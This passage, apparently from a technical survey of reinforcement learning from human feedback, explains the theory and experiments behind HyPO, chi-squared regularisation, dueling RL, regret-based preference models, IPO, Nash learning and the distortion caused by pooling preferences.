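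HyPO, a method designed to test the explanation, combines the DPO loss with a KL penalty on new texts generated by the policy. It uses no reward model and needs no labels for the new texts. The experiment trained Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts and used GPT-4 to judge the summaries, with three runs for each reported result.

| Model | Method | Win rate | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4B | DPO | 42.2% | 44.9 |
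| 1.4B | HyPO | 46.4% | 27.1 |
| 2.8B | DPO | 44.4% | 69.0 |
| 2.8B | HyPO | 50.5% | 49.0 |

HyPO stayed closer to the reference policy than DPO and won more often, as the theory predicts. Its win rates were still below those that other researchers had reported for PPO, so controlling the divergence accounts for only part of the gap. Swamy's later experiments also suggest this, since the gap remained even with equal penalties. Song and colleagues also trained the last four layers of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on general instructions. On the chat benchmark MT-Bench, DPO lowered the model's score from 8.10 to 7.75, while HyPO left it nearly unchanged at 8.09. On AlpacaEval 2.0, the length-corrected win rate rose from 26.0% to 28.4% with DPO and to 30.7% with HyPO.

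The same paper offers an explanation for why DPO often makes preferred texts less likely. Suppose three summaries have feature values of (1, 0), (½, ½) and (0, 1), and the starting policy writes each a third of the time. People compare only the first two and prefer the second, so training shifts weight from the first feature to the second. If the weights change from (1, 1) to (0, 2), the probabilities become 9%, 24% and 67%. The preferred summary becomes less likely because the third has even more of what people seemed to like. If the third is the best, this is what training should do. But if people prefer a balance of the two features, the same step makes the policy worse, and the comparisons can't reveal this because they don't include the third summary.

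### When fresh comparisons help

Pessimism protects a policy from relying on uncertain reward estimates, but it can also leave those estimates uncertain. A cautious program that chooses A gathers no further evidence about C. When people are available to compare more options, a program can instead judge C by a high plausible estimate, $0.69 + 1.22 = 1.91$, and collect new comparisons involving it. The policy improves if C is good, and a few more comparisons will reveal the mistake if it is bad. Theorists call this approach optimism. The bonus that Merk's drone received for manoeuvres on which its reward models disagreed works similarly.

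*Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) brings both approaches into a theory that includes the KL penalty. In this theory the best policy gives varied answers, while in simpler theories it always chooses the answer with the highest reward. The paper proposes pessimistic algorithms for fixed data, optimistic ones for new comparisons, and hybrids that start with fixed data and then collect more. Language models trained with practical versions of these algorithms did better than models trained with DPO. These versions simplify the algorithms in the theorems, so their success is stronger evidence for the general approach than for the theorems.

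New comparisons should help most when the policy has moved to answers that earlier labels cover poorly and people can still tell which of those answers are good. This is consistent with Ziegler's finding that people preferred the online policy's summaries on up to 71% of Reddit posts, while new labels made no difference on the simpler style tasks. Zhu's analysis also suggests requesting comparisons of pairs that differ in ways the earlier data hardly measured. Choosing pairs on which networks disagree is a rough way to do this, and it had mixed results in robotics.

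Gao's formula gives an idea of how much retraining might help. If the policy covers the distance $d$ in $k$ equal stages, with a new reward model for each stage, the predicted gold score rises by

$$b\,d\,\log k.$$

In the earlier PPO example, the gold score peaked at about 1.5. Covering the same distance in four stages would raise that peak by 2.1, assuming that each new reward model has the same coefficients as the last and that the distances add up. Gao and colleagues did not test this calculation, and they expect the formula to fail when the stages become very short. The formula also predicts no reduction in the errors that lower $a$, since retraining does not make the labels less noisy.

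It may be possible to get some of this benefit without new labels. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a method that uses only the original comparisons to repeatedly correct the reward model during training, making it more accurate on the current policy's answers. In the paper's experiments, the policy kept improving after one trained with ordinary PPO had stopped improving. The paper also argues that ordinary RLHF can miss the best policy even with unlimited data from the starting model. This can happen, for example, when the network cannot represent the true reward exactly, because it then fits best where the data are densest, which is on answers the policy gives less often as it trains. Zhu and Zhan rule this out by assuming that the true reward lies in the class they fit.

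### Replacing the KL penalty

The decline could mean that fixed comparisons lack the information needed to choose a better policy, or that the usual algorithms fail to make full use of the information that is there. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), a different group from the one that repeated the summarisation experiments, argue in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* that the algorithms are at least partly responsible, because the KL penalty is too weak.

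They measure coverage by how much likelier the policy's answers are than under the reference policy, averaged over the answers that the policy gives:

$$\text{coverage coefficient} = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right].$$

A large coverage coefficient means that the data contain few examples of what the policy writes. Suppose the reference policy gives a certain bad answer once in a million times, and the reward model wrongly scores it 1.0 higher than every other answer. At $\beta = 0.1$, the best policy under the KL penalty gives this answer about 22,000 times as often, or 2% of the time. The KL divergence is only 0.19, but the coverage coefficient is about 465. If the score is 1.5 higher instead, the policy gives the bad answer 77% of the time.

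Huang's group replaces the KL penalty with one based on the χ² divergence (pronounced "kai squared"). Apart from a constant factor, this divergence is the coverage coefficient minus 1, so it grows quickly when a policy favours answers that are rare in the data. Their algorithm, χPO, combines it with a KL penalty and changes one line of DPO. Wherever the DPO loss contains $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, χPO uses

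$$\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}} + \log\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}.$$

In the example, an answer that the reward model overrates by 1.0 becomes about 9 times as likely, and one that it overrates by 1.5 becomes about 13 times as likely, but both remain extremely rare. An answer's probability grows exponentially with its score under the KL penalty, whereas under the new penalty it grows roughly in proportion to the score when the score is high. The drawback is that a rare answer that really is excellent also stays rare.

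Huang and colleagues proved that χPO needs only single-policy coverage. With enough comparisons, it does about as well as any policy that the data cover well, even if the data cover other policies badly. Unlike Zhu's theorem, theirs does not require the reward to be a weighted sum of known features. χPO is also easy to compute, unlike FREEHAND. The theorem still assumes that people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula and that the network can represent the policy that optimizes the new objective. Huang and colleagues also proved that no algorithm can achieve the same kind of guarantee for preferences that do not come from a single reward.

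Some researchers had tried to make DPO pessimistic by adding a term that rewards the policy for imitating the reference policy's answers. Huang and colleagues proved that this can fail unless the set of possible policies is convex, meaning that any blend of two policies in the set is also in it. The set of policies that a neural network can represent is not generally convex.

χPO's theorem offers an explanation for Gao's finding that a KL penalty did not improve the gold score at a given divergence, since two policies can have the same KL divergence and very different coverage. The researchers also tested χPO on a real language task, comparing it with DPO on the Reddit summaries. Summaries are short and the dataset is unusually well studied, so this says little about long answers or general assistants.

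Two papers from 2025 apply pessimism to more specific problems. *Provably Mitigating Corruption, Overoptimization, and Verbosity Simultaneously in Offline and Online RLHF/DPO* combines a pessimistic estimate of the reward with corrections for faulty labels and for a bias towards long answers. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* proposes a penalty to counter reward hacking and relates it mathematically to pessimism. That argument again assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features, so it does not show that the penalty works as pessimism should when the whole network is trained.

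### How far can a given number of comparisons take a policy?

Gao's group had found no clean formula for the effect of more data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proposed one. They imagine a large collection of possible answers whose true rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $s$. A fraction $p$ of the answers is relevant to any given prompt. With $M$ comparisons and a KL divergence of at most $K$, the average gain in true reward cannot exceed

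$$s\,\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

The data limit arises because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ answers, so on average people have compared at most $2pM$ of the answers relevant to a prompt. The policy can do no better than pick the best of those, and the best of many normal draws rises only with the square root of the logarithm of their number. If $s = 1$ and $p = 0.01$, the gain is at most 3.3 with 10,000 comparisons and 4.5 with a million, so a hundredfold increase in data raises the limit by little more than a third. We can also use the formula to help judge how far to let the policy move, since with 10,000 comparisons the data limit applies once the divergence exceeds 5.3.

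Aouad and colleagues proved that suitable comparisons can come within a constant factor of this limit, even when the labels contain Bradley–Terry noise. They then tested the predicted dependence on $M$. They used a 70-billion-parameter reward model to label up to 300,000 pairs of answers, and trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on these labels. For each proxy, they found the highest gold score that best-of-$N$ sampling could reach with $N$ up to 8,192.

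For the smallest proxy, the predicted curve, based on $\sqrt{\log M}$, explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks across ten dataset sizes. A curve based on $\sqrt M$ explained 80%, and a straight line in $M$ explained 57%. But a curve based on $\log M$ explained 99.0%, and it fitted slightly better than the predicted curve when the labels were noisy. With noise-free labels, the predicted curve had a clearer advantage for the larger proxies. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the benefit of more data shrinks quickly, but weaker evidence for the exact formula.

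The theorem also doesn't explain why the true reward falls, which is the part of Gao's curve that most needs explaining. In the construction that approaches the limit, the proxy score is the average true reward given the comparisons. Extra optimisation against such a score neither helps nor harms, so the true reward levels off instead of falling. Real reward models can be confidently wrong about unfamiliar answers, and Aouad's theory does not predict how wrong they will be. The tests also used no human labels and did not train a policy. They only selected or reweighted answers from a fixed model.

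## Do comparisons carry enough information about what people want?

Most theories of overoptimisation assume that people's choices follow one hidden reward. This is true in the most favourable case, where one person with a fixed reward makes all the comparisons and makes mistakes at the rate that the Bradley–Terry formula predicts. Theorists have proved that a program can then learn a nearly optimal policy from comparisons alone, choosing what to compare as it practises.

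### Learning from duels

This work grew out of the dueling bandit, a version of the slot-machine problem in which the gambler tries two machines at a time and sees only which one did better. In dueling reinforcement learning, the program runs two policies and a person picks the better trajectory. Theorists count the regret of both policies, so a program that keeps testing a good policy against a bad one does poorly.

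Novoseller, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Dueling Posterior Sampling for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, gave what they believe was the first regret guarantee for this problem. Their program keeps a probability distribution over how the world responds to each action and how much reward each action earns. In every round, it takes four steps:

1. It draws two complete guesses at random from the distribution.
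2. It computes the best policy for each guess.
3. It runs both policies and asks the person which trajectory was better.
4. It updates the distribution.

Early on, the guesses differ widely, so the two policies explore different behaviour. As evidence accumulates, both guesses approach the truth and both policies approach the best one. With $S$ states, $A$ actions and $T$ steps of practice, the regret eventually grows at a rate of

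$$S\sqrt{2AT\log A}.$$

For a test problem with six states and two actions, this bound is about $10\sqrt T$. Four times as much practice doubles the total regret, so the average shortfall per step halves. But the guarantee is asymptotic, so it doesn't specify how much practice the program needs before the rate applies. The proof also assumes that the probability of a choice rises linearly with the reward gap, instead of following the logistic curve.

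In three small simulations with synthetic labels, the method was competitive with an algorithm that received the true rewards. For the largest, the underpowered car, the researchers divided position and speed into a grid of 100 states.

Pacchiano, Saha and Lee (2021), in *Dueling RL*, allowed the reward to depend on the whole trajectory, through $d$ known features. Their algorithm keeps every policy that might still be the best. From these it picks the two that differ most in the features whose weights are least certain. If the program already knows how the world responds to actions, regret grows roughly as $d\sqrt T$, regardless of the number of states. If it has to learn this too, the bound also grows with the numbers of states and actions and the length of a trajectory. (The paper's abstract and its main theorem give different formulas for this second bound.)

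Searching through the policies is impractical. With six states, two actions and ten steps, there are $2^{60}$, or about $10^{18}$, deterministic policies that depend only on the current state and the time. The search must also cover policies that depend on everything that has happened so far.

### Turning comparisons back into rewards

Wang, Liu and Jin (2023), in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, place a program between the person and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm, so they don't need to design a new one. The program keeps one reference trajectory and a set of reward functions that fit the person's answers so far. When the algorithm needs the reward for a new trajectory and all the functions give roughly the same one, the program returns it without asking the person. Otherwise, it asks for repeated comparisons between the new trajectory and the reference. The Bradley–Terry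 formula then converts the share of comparisons the new trajectory wins into a reward relative to the reference's.

The algorithm needs no more practice than it would if it could see the rewards, as long as it tolerates small errors in them. The number of questions depends on how complicated the possible reward functions are, not on how long the policy practises, so this takes far less human time than asking about every trajectory. Learning the whole reward function in advance, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT, requires good data, and Wang and colleagues argue that collecting it from scratch is an exploration problem at least as hard as reinforcement learning itself.

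The number of questions can still be enormous. The bound is proportional to $1/\alpha^2$, where $\alpha$ is the smallest slope of the logistic curve over the possible reward gaps, so large gaps increase the number of questions as much here as they increase the number of comparisons in Zhu's analysis of fixed data. If each step can earn a reward of up to 1, longer trajectories allow larger gaps, and going from five steps to ten multiplies $1/\alpha^2$ by about 20,000.

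Wang's group conjectured that a better analysis could lower this bound. *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (2025) presents SE-POPO, an algorithm whose bound does not grow exponentially with the size of the rewards. The paper attributes the exponential growth in earlier bounds to the algorithms themselves as well as to their analysis, and notes that for language models one answer is often almost certain to beat another.

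Repeating the questions is also unrealistic, because a person who compares the same two clips 100 times will remember the earlier answers. Wang and colleagues raise this objection to an extension of their method in which people rank many options at once, since nobody would independently rank several copies of the same two items. A hundred different people could each answer once, but they may not have the same reward function.

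### Why mistakes are informative

Comparisons from a person who never makes mistakes can carry too little information to show which action is best. In an example from Wang's paper, a person always prefers outcome 1 to outcome 2 and outcome 2 to outcome 3. One action leads to outcome 1 or outcome 3 with equal probability, and another always leads to outcome 2. If the rewards for the three outcomes are 0.5, 0 and −1, the first action is worth −0.25 on average, so the second action, worth 0, is better. If the rewards are 1, 0 and −0.5, the first action is worth +0.25 on average and is better. Both sets of rewards predict every comparison correctly, so no number of comparisons between these outcomes can show which action is better.

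Mistakes help because they are more common when the gap in reward is small. But we need to know the formula that connects error rates to gaps before we can convert one into the other. Suppose outcome 1 beats outcome 2 in 70% of comparisons, outcome 2 beats outcome 3 in 80%, and outcome 1 beats outcome 3 in 90.3%. The logistic formula fits these figures with rewards of 0.847, 0 and −1.386. A curve made of straight line segments fits them equally well with rewards of 0.2, 0 and −0.3.

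Suppose the gamble leads to outcome 1 with probability 61% and to outcome 3 with probability 39%. The gamble is worth −0.02 under the logistic rewards and +0.005 under the others, so the best action depends on which curve is right. (The paper swaps the two probabilities, which makes the safe action best under both curves.) Even unlimited comparisons of these three outcomes cannot show which curve is right.

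### Do people add up rewards?

For clips of a robot, the usual formula also assumes that people judge a clip by the sum of its rewards. Suppose a robot loses one point per step until it reaches a goal five steps away. In one clip it takes two steps towards the goal, and in another it takes two steps away. Both clips have a total reward of −2, so the formula predicts that people will choose each half the time. But almost anyone would prefer the clip in which the robot approaches the goal.

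Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people judge how far a clip falls short of the best possible decisions. They call this shortfall the clip's regret, which here describes a single clip and not a whole period of learning. Let $V^*(s)$ be the total reward that the best policy would still collect from state $s$. When actions have predictable results,

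$$\text{regret} = V^*(s_{\text{start}}) - \Big(\sum_t r_t + V^*(s_{\text{end}})\Big).$$

At the start, the best policy would collect −5. After two steps towards the goal, three remain, so the regret is $-5 - (-2 - 3) = 0$. After two steps away, seven remain, and the regret is $-5 - (-2 - 7) = 4$. The logistic function of the difference in regret gives a 98% probability that a person prefers the robot that approaches the goal.

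When results depend on chance, Knox and colleagues adjust the formula so that luck does not count. Buying a lottery ticket remains a bad decision even if the ticket wins. They suspect that people can judge either decisions or outcomes, depending on how they are asked.

Their study used a delivery game on a grid of 100 squares. A van earned $50 for reaching its destination and lost $50 for hitting a sheep, and each move usually cost a dollar or two. People recruited online learned the rules by playing, then each compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips. After removing people who misunderstood the task, the researchers were left with 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

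| Model of how people choose | Average loss on unseen preferences |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 0.69 |
| Sum of rewards | 0.62 |
| Regret | 0.57 |

The regret model predicted the preferences better, but neither model predicted them well. A loss of 0.57 is equivalent to giving the person's actual choice a probability of about 57%, compared with 54% for a loss of 0.62. Some of this loss was unavoidable, because the loss on every answer of "same" is at least 0.69.

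More direct evidence comes from pairs with the same difference in summed reward. Among these, people still tended to prefer the clip that left the van in a better position relative to where it began, with a correlation of about 0.3.

The researchers then learned a reward function under each model and computed the best policy for it. The regret model produced a near-optimal policy more often with roughly 20 to 90 preferences, and both models always did with about 180 or more. The data included a second batch of clips that the researchers had chosen solely to help the summed model. Without that batch, the summed model led to policies worse than moving at random.

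The evidence comes from one simple game, and the researchers had taught the participants its rewards. Computing regret also requires knowing the best behaviour under every reward function the program considers. Knox and colleagues approximated that behaviour using a set of policies prepared in advance, which is much harder to do for a physical robot.

Regret also avoids a mathematical weakness of summed rewards. If the robot's reward per step is raised from −1 to +1, the summed model predicts the same choices between equally long clips, but the best policy becomes avoiding the goal forever. Knox and colleagues think this may partly explain why researchers so often make every attempt the same length, as Christiano's group did. They also proved that unlimited comparisons based on regret are enough to identify the best policies, even if the person never makes a mistake.

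*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines what happens if people judge by regret but the program assumes they add up rewards. This error may do little harm. The program learns a "reward" of zero for the best action in each state and a negative number for every other action, so always taking the highest-scoring action is still optimal. But comparisons cannot rule out a constant added to every reward, and a large enough constant would again reward the robot for never finishing.

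*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) proposes training people, and designing the screens they use, so that their answers follow the model of preferences built into the program. This could make the answers easier to interpret, but they would then depend partly on what the researchers had taught people to look for.

The two models of preference make identical predictions when both clips start in the same state, run to the end of the task and involve no chance outside the policy's own choices. These conditions usually hold when a language model answers a single prompt, as with two complete summaries of the same post, so Knox's results matter mainly for robots and longer tasks.

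### Preferences that run in a circle

Suppose people prefer summary A to B, B to C and C to A, each in 60% of comparisons. The Bradley–Terry formula then requires A's reward to be 0.41 higher than B's, B's 0.41 higher than C's, and C's 0.41 higher than A's. No three numbers can satisfy this. The best fit gives all three summaries the same reward and predicts 50% for every pair. Its loss is 0.693, while a model that predicted the true percentages would have a loss of 0.673. The reward model's loss would therefore be close to the lowest possible, even though the model had learned none of these preferences.

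Such a circle can arise even if every reader is consistent. Suppose a third of readers care most about accuracy and rank the summaries A, B, C. Another third care about coverage and rank them B, C, A, and the rest want brevity and rank them C, A, B. Two thirds of readers then prefer A to B, two thirds B to C, and two thirds C to A. If each reader also gives the wrong answer 20% of the time, all three figures fall to exactly 60%. Wang and colleagues also cite experiments by the psychologist Amos Tversky, published in 1969, in which even one person's preferences did not always form a consistent ranking.

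### When pooled answers favour the wrong option

Pooling can also mislead when there are only two options. Suppose 70% of people favour A with a reward gap of 1, and 30% favour B with a gap of 3. The first group picks A in 73.1% of comparisons and the second in 4.7%, so A wins

$$0.7 \times 0.731 + 0.3 \times 0.047 = 52.6\%$$

of the comparisons. Yet the average reward favours B, by $0.3 \times 3 - 0.7 \times 1 = 0.2$. This happens because each answer is a single vote. Someone with a gap of 3 already picks B 95% of the time, so a stronger preference could hardly add any more votes.

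A reward model trained on the pooled answers scores A 0.10 higher than B. Reinforcement learning then magnifies this mistake. If the reference policy writes A and B equally often, the best policy at $\beta = 0.1$ writes A 74% of the time. More comparisons from the same people would only make the estimate of 0.10 more precise.

Whether B is the better choice is debatable. The reward gap measures how consistently a person chooses, which may not reflect how much they care. Someone may always choose British spelling over American without minding much. Adding one person's reward to another's assumes that both are on the same scale, which comparisons alone cannot establish.

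### IPO: stop at a fixed margin

In 2023, Mohammad Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues proposed IPO, which maximises the probability of winning a comparison, minus the usual KL penalty. They were concerned about pairs in which one answer always wins. The Bradley–Terry formula then implies an infinite reward gap, and DPO can keep lowering the rejected answer's probability towards zero however large $\beta$ is. IPO instead sets a target for the margin:

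$$\text{loss} = \Big(\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)} - \frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2.$$

At $\beta = 0.1$ the target margin is 5, so training stops once the ratio of the preferred answer's probability to the rejected one's has grown about 150-fold. If people choose the first answer only 60% of the time, the conflicting labels partly cancel and the loss is smallest at a margin of 1.

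IPO uses win probabilities directly, so it doesn't need a reward that explains the choices. But an answer's probability of winning depends on its opponent. In the circle, suppose the opponent is C 80% of the time, A 10% and B 10%. B then wins 57% of its comparisons and A wins 43%, even though people prefer A to B. IPO also chooses A in the example with 70% and 30%, because counting wins doesn't reveal when a minority has stronger preferences. Online IPO beat offline IPO in Tang's experiments, which shows that the new loss doesn't remove the need for fresh text either.

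### Nash learning: find a policy that no other can beat

Another response is to treat the choice of policy as a game. Two players each pick a policy, and a player wins if people prefer their policy's answer. The solution, called the von Neumann winner, is a policy that wins at least half the time against any other policy. In the circle of three summaries, it writes each one a third of the time. A policy that always wrote the same summary would lose 60% of comparisons to one of the others.

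A von Neumann winner always exists, even when no reward fits every choice. Wang and colleagues show how to find one by having two copies of a learning algorithm play against each other. After each round, a person compares the results, and the preferred copy receives a reward of 1 and the other 0. When people judge only the final state, such as how clean a kitchen is, ordinary algorithms that tolerate changing rewards are enough. For small problems, their bound on the number of comparisons grows as $S^2AH^3/\epsilon^2$, where $H$ is the number of steps and $\epsilon$ is the permitted error. For a class of larger problems, the bound grows as $H^{14}/\epsilon^7$, so halving the permitted error would multiply the bound by 128.

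Rémi Munos and colleagues applied the idea to language models in 2023 under the name Nash learning from human feedback. They trained a preference model that reads two answers together and predicts which one people will choose, then looked for a KL-penalised solution to the game. They tested the method on text summarisation.

The policy now trains against an opponent that changes as it learns. It may also need broader data, since Huang's group proved that data covering one good policy is not enough when no single reward can represent the preferences. The solution to the game may not be what people want from an assistant. If A, B and C are three answers to a medical question, a patient may prefer consistent advice to a random choice among them. When 70% favour A and 30% favour B, Nash learning without a KL penalty always picks A, because A wins 52.6% of comparisons.

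### Hidden context: ask who is choosing

Anand Siththaranjan, Cassidy Laidlaw and Dylan Hadfield-Menell (2023) examined what happens when people's choices depend on information missing from the reward model's input, which they call hidden context. This may be the reader's taste, or whether the instructions asked for the more helpful answer or the more harmless one. Their method predicts a range of possible rewards for each answer, so developers can use a wide range as a sign that people disagree. A cautious policy can then avoid answers that some people would rate very badly.

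A range does not show who disagrees, and pooled comparisons may not even show that people disagree. We would see the same 52.6% as in the earlier example if everyone had a reward gap of 0.10. If the program recorded who gave each answer and collected several answers per person, it could separate the two groups, because their answers differ greatly. Each group could then have its own policy. This requires personal data and more labels from each person, and it doesn't help when everyone must share one answer.

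### How much can pooling cost?

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures the possible loss. It assumes that each person's choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula, with their own utilities for how much each answer is worth to them. A method's distortion is the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility the method achieves. A distortion of 5 means that, in the worst case, people could have been five times better off on average.

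Such a loss can arise when a small group strongly prefers one option and a large group slightly prefers the other. Suppose utilities lie between 0 and 1, and each difference is multiplied by $k = 10$ before the logistic function is applied. For 9% of people, A is worth 1 and B is worth 0. For the other 91%, A is worth 0 and B is worth 0.02. The large group picks B in 55% of comparisons, which is just enough for B to win 50.03% overall. The average utility is 0.09 for A and 0.018 for B, so a program that picks the winner gives people about a fifth of the utility they would get from A.

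Gölz and colleagues proved that no method can guarantee a distortion much below $k/2$ when $k$ is large, and that Nash learning achieves this bound. The distortion of RLHF and DPO is at least about $k$ even without a KL penalty. With the penalty, their distortion can grow exponentially with $k$ or have no limit, depending on which pairs people compared. These results are a reason to prefer Nash learning even when every individual has a reward. But they describe the worst possible population, and the loss in a real one may be much smaller.

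*The Sign Estimator* (2025) proposes a simpler change, replacing the reward model's cross-entropy loss with one that depends only on whether the model predicts the right winner. The new loss can recover the order of average utilities if people's differences are balanced enough. It could not correct the example with 70% and 30%, because the option that wins most comparisons there does not have the higher average reward.

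A policy with a high average reward can still serve some people badly. In the example with groups of 70% and 30%, choosing B raises the average reward but leaves the larger group worse off, so a developer still has to decide how to weigh the groups. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) studies distortion for groups of people.

### Bradley–Terry as a way of ranking

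A defender of the Bradley–Terry formula can accept all these examples and still use it, because its scores can rank answers usefully even if people don't choose as it assumes. Suppose each answer has its own adjustable score $r_i$, and people compare answers $i$ and $j$ a total of $n_{ij}$ times. At the best fit,

$$\sum_j n_{ij}\,\sigma(r_i - r_j) = \text{number of comparisons that answer } i \text{ won}.$$

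The fitted model therefore predicts the right total number of wins for every answer. If people compare all pairs equally often, answers with more wins get higher scores, whatever process produced the choices. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that this is the Borda count, a voting rule that ranks candidates by their average support against the others. In the circle, all three answers get equal scores, which is reasonable because each wins half its comparisons.

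Hao Sun, Yunyi Shen and Jean-François Ton made a related defence in 2024, arguing that a reward model only has to put answers in the right order and that ordinary classifiers can also do this. The order is enough for best-of-$N$ sampling, since doubling every score or squashing large ones does not change which answer comes first. The accuracy of the 2020 reward models also suggests that departures from the formula did little harm on Reddit summaries.

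The ranking is less trustworthy when people compare some pairs much more often than others. In the circle, if nearly all comparisons are between A and B, the fitted scores put A first, C second and B last, but if nearly all are between B and C, the scores put B first. Real datasets seldom cover all pairs equally, and researchers who collect comparisons online deliberately concentrate on answers from the current policy.

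Reinforcement learning also uses the sizes of the scores, because they determine how strongly the policy favours one answer over another. A robot choosing between a safe action and a gamble likewise needs to know how much better one outcome is than another. In Wang's example, two sets of rewards rank the outcomes identically but make different actions optimal.
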